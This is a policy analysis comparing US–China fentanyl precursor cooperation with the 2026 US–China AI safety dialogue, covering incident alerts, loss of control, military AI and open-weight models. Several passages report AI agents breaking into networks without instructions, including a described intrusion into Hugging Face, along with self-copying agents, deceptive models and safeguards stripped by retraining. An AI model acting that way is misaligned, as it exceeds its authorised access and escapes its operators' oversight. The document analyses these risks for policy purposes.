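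Smallpox shows how different those interests could be. The Soviet Union kept importing cases from India and Pakistan, while the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. Eradication would solve both problems, and each superpower also expected to gain prestige from it, so neither had to pay the other to support it.

Fentanyl offers China no such direct gain. The brief instead uses it as an example of how summits can force officials to act. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, led the delegation that raised precursors with Xi in October 2023. Because its members came from both parties, Xi had reason to think that the issue would outlast Biden's presidency. Biden and Xi made their agreement a month later and reviewed progress in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. According to the brief, no leader wants to be seen breaking a promise to another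 leader, so a coming meeting gives ministries a deadline.

This explanation fits the dates of China's announcements well. However, a deadline encourages officials to finish whatever they can show by then, and a new list of chemicals is much easier to finish than a prosecution. The brief also says that the process saved American lives, which goes beyond the evidence on overdose deaths.

### Paying for results

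Liu calls China a "conditional partner" that acts when fentanyl becomes a top priority in its wider diplomacy with Washington. In her June 2026 testimony, she compares how two presidents tried to meet China's conditions. Biden rebuilt the channels for officials and police to talk, while Trump used tariffs to make fentanyl a leading issue between the two governments.

Biden's working group and the tariffs both led to new Chinese rules, but Liu finds no public evidence that either produced lasting enforcement. The working group published too little for Congress to judge its effect. Tariffs gave Beijing a stronger reason to act, but they could also lead it to offer "visible regulatory steps" without making local officials follow through. The same problem arises in the worked example when payment is made on the announcement.

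Liu recommends combining the two approaches and judging China by what happens after it lists a chemical. She would look for results such as refused export licences, customs seizures, prosecutions, closed companies, deleted advertisements and blocked payments. She wants Congress to require a report on these every six months, with a classified part to protect investigations. The report would also measure how quickly China responds when American agencies identify a new chemical, and record whether sanctioned companies return under other names.

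Washington could check some of this without China's help. The House Select Committee on the CCP found more than 31,000 offers of illicit chemicals on just seven Chinese trading sites, and repeating that search would show whether sellers had gone or changed their wording. The committee also reports that a cryptocurrency analysis company used payments to Chinese precursor makers to predict how much fentanyl American officers would seize at the border a few weeks later.

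Liu cites US Treasury findings that the Mexican bank CIBanco processed more than $2.1 million in payments from Mexican companies to Chinese precursor suppliers between 2021 and 2024. In June 2025, the Treasury acted against CIBanco and two other Mexican financial institutions, which put pressure on the sellers' income without requiring any concession from Beijing.

Outside evidence of this kind cannot replace Chinese records, because sellers can move to private messaging and other forms of payment. But it would help Washington detect when China is not enforcing its rules, so Washington would need to offer less in return for real enforcement.

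## How Washington and Beijing weigh AI risks

Washington and Beijing rank the dangers of AI differently, even though AI, unlike fentanyl, could do serious harm in both countries and companies in both build advanced systems. Many Chinese analysts also suspect that Washington uses safety talks to hold China back, while Trump argues that slowing US development would help China catch up.

### Geneva and the freeze

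Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside to talk about AI as well as drugs, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans focused on misuse of AI, including possible misuse by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a commentary by a participant in unofficial talks between experts, reports that some Americans complained afterwards that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. A few months later the United States organised a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

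In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the specialist newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. If so, the talks achieved more than the American complaints suggest.

Official talks on AI risks then stopped for two years. The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving them, and the two governments argued mainly about chips. But when Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he listed AI as an area for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025). Chinese experts were more direct. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister,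 urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

### Mythos brings the talks back

Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software and could reportedly combine them quickly into a working attack. Anthropic said that most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired, and allowed only its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists to use the model. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing.

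Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos was a major reason for the change, much as Chernobyl pushed governments to agree on reporting nuclear accidents. The dates fit that explanation well for Washington but less well for Beijing, because Chinese experts had been asking for talks since January. The model did get attention in Beijing, where an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, cited it in May as evidence of how quickly AI was advancing.

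Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to open an official dialogue. China's foreign ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials were negotiating tariffs that weekend, which makes it easy for either side to link the two issues. It also revives the American complaint about Geneva, that the wrong people attended.

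### The proposal for incident warnings

In New York, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Li said the talks had been "not bad" but gave no answer to the proposal.

Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their announcements side by side, and the wording is almost identical. The main difference is that the White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI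 tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The use of "AI" in China's announcement suggests that they had not.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network without instructions, Chinese officials might mistake it for an American attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that governments could misread malfunctioning AI systems in this way. If the American company discovered the break-in, a prompt warning would give Beijing another explanation before it decided how to respond.

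However, sending the warning would reveal what the model could do and which safeguards had failed, and the company might face lawsuits. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack could claim it was an accident.

Berkowitz notes that the two governments have not said which incidents would qualify for an alert through the channel. By mid-November they also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold, a government that stays silent about a serious incident can claim that it did not think the incident qualified.

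On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the Shenzhen summit on 19 November would advance the dialogue. Both governments had promised another exchange that month, but neither appears to have published an account of a separate session.

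### Six risks compared

China's most detailed official statement on AI risks is its AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts nearly thirty risks in the framework. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn parts of it into binding standards faster than the United States would. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, already cites a version 3.0.

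Sheehan and Singer think the framework was not written mainly to impress foreigners, although it came with an official English translation. The committee released it during a domestic cybersecurity event, and the first version had led to work on Chinese technical standards within four months. The framework is therefore better evidence of Chinese thinking than a speech at the United Nations would be, but it doesn't show which of its many risks the leadership would spend money or political effort on.

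The table separates what each government says from the rules and tests that exist.

| Risk | Washington's stated position | Beijing's stated position | Rules and testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | A main purpose of the talks | A risk in the national framework | Non-binding Chinese guidance; more advanced testing in the United States |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | A shared threat, but also a threat from Chinese models | Experts want warnings and protection for critical infrastructure | An agreed incident channel without published thresholds |
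| Loss of control | Bessent wants humans in command; Trump dismisses fears for humanity | Xi wants AI always under human control | State law in California; non-binding Chinese guidance |
| AI in nuclear command | Humans must keep control | Humans must keep control | A joint statement from 2024 |
| Threats to political stability | No visible place on its agenda for the talks | A central concern of the Communist Party | Binding Chinese content rules |
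| Falling behind | Trump's main concern | Development comes before risk in practice | American chip controls; Chinese efforts to build its own chips |

### Misuse and cyberattack

The two governments' interests are closest on misuse of AI by people neither controls. In May, Bessent said the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. China's framework warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data.

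Controls in one country would do little if the other had none. Geopolitechs points out that if Washington locked down its most capable models and Beijing did not, a terrorist group could get similar abilities from a Chinese system, and vice versa. Fentanyl traffickers exploit a similar gap through substitution.

The burden of preventing misuse would fall unequally, though. Chinese companies have released many open models, which anyone can download and modify. Once a model is public, its developer can't take it back. The framework acknowledges that such models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only remedy is for developers and evaluators to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. A stricter remedy would restrict a product that Chinese companies give to millions of lawful users. Beijing made roughly the same argument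 about industrial chemicals.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has already made the equivalent argument about AI. She supports cooperation to counter cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud and to protect critical infrastructure, but says security must not become an excuse for restricting open models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

Cyberattacks are harder to treat as a shared threat because both governments have cyber forces. Before the New York talks, Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. Two months later, Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's technological lead was the best defence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A stronger American lead does nothing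 to reassure Beijing, however. Cooperation could help both countries against a criminal gang, but it would help less against an attack that one of the two governments ordered.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its developers and operators can no longer direct or stop. On this risk, the two presidents' public positions are the reverse of what the fentanyl case might suggest. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told him that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned at the same summit that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews'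 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Chinese framework is consistent with Xi's words. Under its principles for trustworthy AI, which begin with human control, people should keep the final decision at critical stages. It also suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" so that operators can stop a system quickly in an emergency. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0.

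Chinese practice lags behind this language. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models is behind America's. A Chinese standard for responding to AI emergencies mentions those risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. Some Chinese researchers do work on these risks, including some who have tried to measure how likely AI agents are to copy themselves. China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as pivotal but facing substantial challenges at home.

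The unofficial talks show a similar gap. Geopolitechs finds that Chinese officials and companies still mostly discuss chip restrictions, registering models with regulators, content rules and copyright. The American experts, by contrast, worry about models that deceive people or act without permission, and want systems that give early warning of a catastrophe. Some have suggested that both countries build a mandatory "killing switch" into their most advanced systems.

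Comparing the presidents alone would suggest that China worries more than the United States about losing control of AI, but comparing experts and testing would suggest the opposite. Neither government has shown how much progress it would give up to reduce the risk. Xi's phrase also has a domestic meaning that Western readers can miss. As Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control.

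When Americans ask China to do more on AI safety, Chinese experts question why the United States, which has no general federal AI law, should lead the conversation. Americans reply that California has a law on advanced AI, SB 53, and that federal consumer protection and cybersecurity rules already apply.

### Nuclear and military decisions

Before 2026, the two presidents had reached only one public agreement on an AI risk, which was to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Neither government had to give up any technology or let the other inspect anything, which probably made agreement easier. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to extend the agreement to Britain, France and Russia and add practical rules for assessing risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so governments would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

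Bessent said in November 2026, after Shenzhen, that Trump and Xi had made a wider commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's quotes, his description of its scope varied. At one point he said "any military decisions", and at others only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation".

The wording matters because a rule for any military decision would apply to a drone that picks a single target, while a rule for launching major operations might not apply to that drone once a general had ordered the campaign. Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't clarify the wording, because it mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. The governments had separately agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

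### Political stability

Beijing has done more to control politically sensitive AI content than to reduce any other AI risk. Sheehan and Singer find that this aim has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part. China has also finalised standards for labelling AI-generated content. These rules apply to products people use every day, whereas much of the advice on catastrophic risks remains voluntary.

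This can cause confusion even when the two sides use the same words. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials can use it for an unreliable model or a politically dangerous one. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese political language, argued in July 2025 that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. It criticised the belief that the two were converging, and named Sheehan among those who saw signs of this.

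The framework released two months later supports parts of both arguments. It gives much more attention to weapons and loss of control, as Sheehan would expect, but content risks remain central. There is some room for practical cooperation, such as the exchanges Cai proposes on detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from. An American official could accept those without accepting the censorship that Beijing also considers part of AI safety.

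### The fear of falling behind

Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in AI. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Trump resists calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help Chinese companies catch up. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken America's lead.

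Beijing also puts development first, though its leaders talk about safety more than Washington's do. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". China's AI+ Plan aims to spread AI throughout the economy, which the leadership hopes will help with falling prices and an ageing population.

In spring 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and the US government's AI testing centre reportedly put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Geopolitechs argues that this narrow gap makes Washington more willing to talk. If American companies had to wait for safety reviews before releasing their models, Chinese rivals would gain on them unless those rivals had to wait too. But the narrow gap is also Trump's best argument against requiring the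 reviews at all.

Chip policy provides the best evidence of what each government will make sacrifices for. Washington forbids Nvidia, an American company, to sell its most advanced chips to China, giving up sales to protect the American lead. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks China's chips are many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is accepting weaker technology now to depend less on the United States later. Neither government has publicly made a comparable sacrifice to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

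### Beijing's fear of containment

Stanciuc reports that China's most consistent aim has been to reopen the issue of chips, which Washington has refused to do. Greer said the New York talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The American side wanted to discuss cyberattacks, misuse and incidents, and could do so without offering the concession China wanted most.

According to Geopolitechs, Chinese analysts are suspicious because the United States calls China a strategic rival, tightens controls on its hardware, and then asks it to accept limits in the name of safety. Some think Washington has long relied on pressure when it had a large lead, and sought rules when its lead was small.

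Inspection makes the suspicion worse, because outsiders checking how a company built an advanced model may need its training data, its code and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Chinese experts worry that joint tests would let American intelligence collect all of these. Tests that only question a finished model are less intrusive, but they reveal less about whether a company is keeping its promises. Cai wants the two countries to exchange testing methods and incident reports, and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States designed alone.

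Chinese analysts also doubt that American promises will last. They fear that Congress or a later president could use China's concessions as evidence that it had broken the rules. China's continued place on the Majors List gives them some reason for this fear. A deal between only two powers would also be hard to reconcile with China's claim to speak for developing countries. China launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and many Chinese experts prefer to work through the United Nations.

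The fear of containment is partly justified. American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead, and they use chip controls to do it. But that fear is a much less convincing objection to the incident channel, which puts no limit on what Chinese companies can build. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed to allow for this distinction before the May summit, when he called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

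### Chips and distillation

Chips still affect US–China relations, although they were excluded from the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Rules that cover only shipments to China do not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in these centres to train models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts consider the new curbs a test of the improvement in relations.

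The two countries also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In a White House memo before the May summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

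Distillation is hard to police for much the same reason as the precursor trade. A single question to a chatbot looks the same whether a student or a rival laboratory sends it, so a company has to identify the customer or notice a suspicious pattern across many accounts. The dispute also makes safety cooperation harder. American companies that believe Chinese laboratories are copying their models will hesitate to explain their testing methods, which are among the things Bessent hopes to exchange.

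Bessent insists that competition will not affect the agreement on military AI. So far the disputes haven't stopped the talks. Xi called for more cooperation on AI safety three days after the new chip restrictions, whereas in 2022 Beijing suspended drug cooperation within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But China has other reasons for patience, including the trade truce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy.

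## What the fentanyl case implies for AI agreements

No author seems to have compared the fentanyl talks with the AI talks in detail. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied AI diplomacy at the research organisation GovAI, comes closest. He cites China's 2022 suspension of law enforcement talks as one of several warnings for AI negotiators. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, compares AI with the trade war instead. Most of the parallels below are therefore inferences from the records of the two sets of talks, and the fentanyl record has only a few turning points.

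### When both countries gain

In the earlier example, controlling precursors left China 3 worse off, so Washington had to offer payment or make a threat. Many AI safeguards would protect both the country that adopts them and its rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safeguards such as testing and delayed releases burden the country that adopts them by 4 and benefit each country by 3.

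| | China adopts safeguards | China does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States adopts safeguards** | Each: 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | United States: 3 − 4 = −1; China: 3 |
| **United States does not** | United States: 3; China: 3 − 4 = −1 | Each: 0 |

A country that acts alone loses 1, so neither will act alone. If both act, each gains 2, but each would gain 3 if only the other acted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent came close to describing one on 8 September 2026, when he ruled out a pause in AI development: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

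Reciprocity can solve this problem, though it could not solve the fentanyl one. Each country can keep its safeguards for as long as the other does and drop them if the other cheats, so neither has to compensate the other for cooperating. Over ten rounds, honest cooperation brings each country 20. A country that cheats gets 3 a round until the other notices, and nothing after that, so it gains by cheating from the start only if it stays undetected for at least seven rounds. With AI, fewer rounds might be enough, because secret work could produce a lead that lasts after the cheating is discovered. If that lead were worth 10, a country would gain by cheating undetected for four rounds.

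Countries will adopt some safeguards without an agreement. A country that gains 5 from its own safeguards will accept a burden of 4 whatever its rival does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and thinks the most important decisions will be domestic ones that each government makes for its own security.

### When one government doubts the danger

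The table above assumes that both governments believe in the risk. Suppose one still values each country's safeguards at 3, but the other thinks they are worth less.

| Value the doubting government puts on each country's safeguards | Its result if both adopt them | What could produce a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Reciprocity |
| 1.5 | 3 − 4 = −1 | A payment of between 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Nothing, because the other government gains only 2 |

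Reciprocity alone fails when the value is below 2, and no payment works either once it is below 1. This result is harsher than in the fentanyl example, where the American gain of 20 left plenty of room for compensation.

Evidence can reduce a government's doubt about AI risk, whereas no briefing could have changed how much harm fentanyl did in China. A demonstration that raised the doubting government's estimate from 0.5 to above 2 would have the same effect as a payment, at almost no expense. The Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to open the September talks with a technical briefing on an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

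Evidence from a rival is hard to trust, though. A government that warns its rival about a dangerous technology also benefits if the rival slows down, which is why Chinese analysts suspect that US warnings are a means of containment. And a government that hopes to be compensated for cooperating has a reason to pretend it doubts the danger.

### Which risks fit which pattern

| Pattern | AI risks that roughly fit | What might produce action |
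| --- | --- | --- |
| Each country gains by acting alone | AI control of nuclear launch; unreliable AI in a country's own power grid | Domestic decisions, with talks to spread better methods |
| Both gain if both act | Terrorist misuse of powerful models; a race that leaves too little time for testing | Matching safeguards that each side can observe |
| The harm runs mostly one way | Copying of American models by Chinese firms; an American AI agent loose in Chinese networks | Payment or pressure |
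| One country's loss is the other's gain | State cyberattacks; most military uses of AI | Little beyond crisis communication |

The nuclear entry is the easiest to defend. MacCarthy and Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that both governments already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons in 2024, and negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement still took more than a year of talks. Sullivan says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, so he has some reason to stress how hard the work was. But if a promise that changed nobody's plans took more than a year, one that delays a profitable product will probably take longer.

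Even when a risk threatens both countries, an agreement can require a payment if the burden is unequal, as it would be with limits on open models. If such limits raised China's burden from 4 to 7, joint action would leave China 1 worse off while the United States still gained 2. The two governments would then have to bargain over compensation, as with fentanyl, but with a much smaller joint gain to divide.

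Loss of control may even reverse the two countries' roles. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party is probably confident in its own labs and worried that an American lab will rush out a model under pressure from investors. Washington would then be asked to police its companies for another country's benefit, and American officials who found Beijing's answers on precursors evasive may give similar ones. Chinese state media have already said that the United States should investigate its own AI companies before it asks China to restrict anything.

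### How far the comparison holds

China has at least 160,000 chemical companies, and its police struggle to find the few that supply traffickers. China Focus estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations work at the frontier of AI in the US and China combined. Officials can summon the chief executive of each one, and Beijing has done something close to that. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry brought in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

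Weak inspection is therefore a much poorer excuse in AI than in chemicals. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of leading open models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so it must have judged the risk acceptable. Having few firms to oversee does not ensure good conduct, however. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Each AI firm also matters far more to its government than a precursor broker does, so Beijing would feel the loss of DeepSeek much more than the loss of a broker in Wuhan.

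Substitution could make AI harder to control than precursors. Nobody can recall an open model once its weights are public, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can get round its safeguards by retraining it. A precursor seller has to ship another drum for every batch, which gives customs officers another chance to stop it, whereas a model has to leave the developer's servers only once. Alibaba's Qwen already has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face alone.

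Controls in one country can also lead users to switch to the other's products. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable from the public. On 27 July the Chinese company Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3. A foreign customer who lost access to an American model could download a Chinese one without permission, though it might be less capable.

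However, an engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's best models on a dangerous scale. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). That protection will weaken as smaller models improve. Open models also help defenders. An open Chinese model helped to contain the agent in the Hugging Face incident, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

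Chinese experts are considering a system like drug scheduling. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed that developers register ordinary open models with regulators, submit frontier models to a security review and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a move away from open weights. If China adopts such rules to protect itself, Washington would not need to offer anything in return. As with the precursor list, much would depend on how quickly regulators moved a model into a higher tier, but a late decision on a model would be useless.

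In both cases, enforcement is hard to see from outside. Sullivan observes that counting missiles is easier than counting algorithms or working out what each can do. Promises about open models are an exception, since anyone with an internet connection can see whether a company has published its weights. Chips are a partial exception because they are physical objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged treaty that would begin with secure communication channels and research on verification, and end with a ban on training above a set threshold, backed by monitoring of chip production and use. Under such a treaty, a government that keeps its refusals of chemical permits private would have to accept far more intrusion than it ever has on fentanyl.

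The AI talks are at least as exposed to outside disputes. In August, CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* quoted the analyst Paul Triolo warning that punishing Chinese firms for copying American models could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and the September summit. Washington later published a warning about the practice that month, but both meetings still took place. That is encouraging, though the dialogue has not yet faced a crisis over Taiwan. Fentanyl and AI have not stayed separate either. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that the United States also asked for more controls on fentanyl precursors at the summit that produced the AI channel.

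### Talk narrowly and press hard

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, takes the hardest line. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that Beijing fears falling behind more than it fears terrorists with AI, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He argues that China will not accept limits that stop it from catching up while it is only about eight months behind.

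McGuire would therefore limit talks to safety while closing the loopholes in chip controls, which he thinks could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Beijing would then have a reason to seek limits on the much stronger American systems, and would fear being caught if it cheated. The alternative he gives is to wait for a disaster. He says the United States and the Soviet Union got nowhere in nuclear negotiations until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both, and that within about nine months they had signed agreements on a hotline and on nuclear tests.

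The fentanyl record supports McGuire's doubts about goodwill, since the working group led to new rules but few known prosecutions of precursor sellers. It offers less support for pressure, because Liu found no public evidence that the tariffs produced lasting enforcement, and blacklisting the forensic institute made cooperation worse. The tariffs at least offered China relief in return for action. McGuire would keep chip controls out of the talks, so the US would not ease them in return for better Chinese safety work.

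His plan could also be self-defeating. If it worked, the United States would be two years ahead and would have little reason to accept limits on its own systems, the only thing he expects Beijing to want from a deal.

### Talk but sign nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns against formal limits of any kind, based on the history of two treaties. The naval treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage, and when Japan left the system in 1934, the other powers had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. After the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects AI treaties to fare worse, because a research programme that keeps to a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. It favours continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels.

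The biological weapons case is a better argument than the naval treaties. Everyone could count battleships and Japan left openly, so poor verification was hardly the problem with those treaties. On fentanyl, China often announced more than it enforced, as R Street would predict. But the United States committed to very little in those deals and so risked little when China fell short, which means they don't test the danger that worries R Street most, that an honest country will restrict itself while the other side cheats.

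Formal rules also achieved things that talk had not. The class-wide rule helped end most direct shipments of fentanyl, and each new listing gave American officials a Chinese law to cite, which is more than a voluntary norm would give them.

### Exchange methods and don't bargain

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, and MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between specialists in which neither side gives anything up in return for the other's action. Sheehan's best argument is that AI safety is a problem that keeps changing and that people have to want to solve, so a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. He would share a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. He also thinks experts can learn a lot from whether their counterparts understand a risk, without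 having to trust them.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, his colleague Singer (2026) would start with how to test models for extreme risks. Singer thinks this has become more realistic since 2024, because Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests and a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's.

Some of the fentanyl record fits this approach well. Scientists and police exchanged samples and laboratory data before China's 2017 listings, and investigators kept working together through the 2025 tariffs. Fulcrum's *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High* suggests that drugs may be one of the most substantive areas of cooperation after the May 2026 summit, though they did not make the headlines.

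Cooperation went furthest, however, where China had its own reason to act, as with methamphetamine and illegal currency dealing. Years of exchanges did not get China to pursue sellers of unlisted precursors as vigorously. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to make open models more secure but would not press China to restrict them. That leaves aside the risk whose burden is most unequal. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough. Domino Theory's *The U.S. and China Try Again on Fentanyl* reports a blunter view common among experts, that China uses working groups to make promises and then stall.

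There is also a dispute about how technical the exchange should be. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that earlier contact between experts made it possible for Washington to share with the Soviet Union a technology for locking nuclear weapons. But it warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. It favors subjects such as incident reporting, where China has practical experience because all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

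### Keep shared risks apart from containment

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, makes the Chinese case for cooperation. She would begin talks with misuse by criminals and terrorists, then add malfunctions of advanced systems and wider social harms, such as those to children. The governments could name types of critical infrastructure that neither side's AI should attack. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and wants researchers to be able to take part without fear that it will make later travel harder. Chinese state media are blunter about the underlying condition, demanding a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition.

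The fentanyl case shows why the demand is reasonable. Washington punished a Chinese police laboratory over Xinjiang and then needed its help with drugs. China stayed on the Majors List after it resumed cooperation. But Beijing tied drug cooperation to Taiwan in August 2022, so Washington is not alone in failing to keep the issues separate. A rule against sanctions before meetings would also be easy to exploit, because with three or four summits a year, a meeting is nearly always coming up. Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not said publicly what it wants from the dialogue.

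### Lessons for an agreement

An AI agreement should reward enforcement. It should hold back part of any reward, as Washington did at Busan but not at Woodside, and tie that part to conduct that outsiders can observe, such as a developer not releasing a model that has failed an agreed test.

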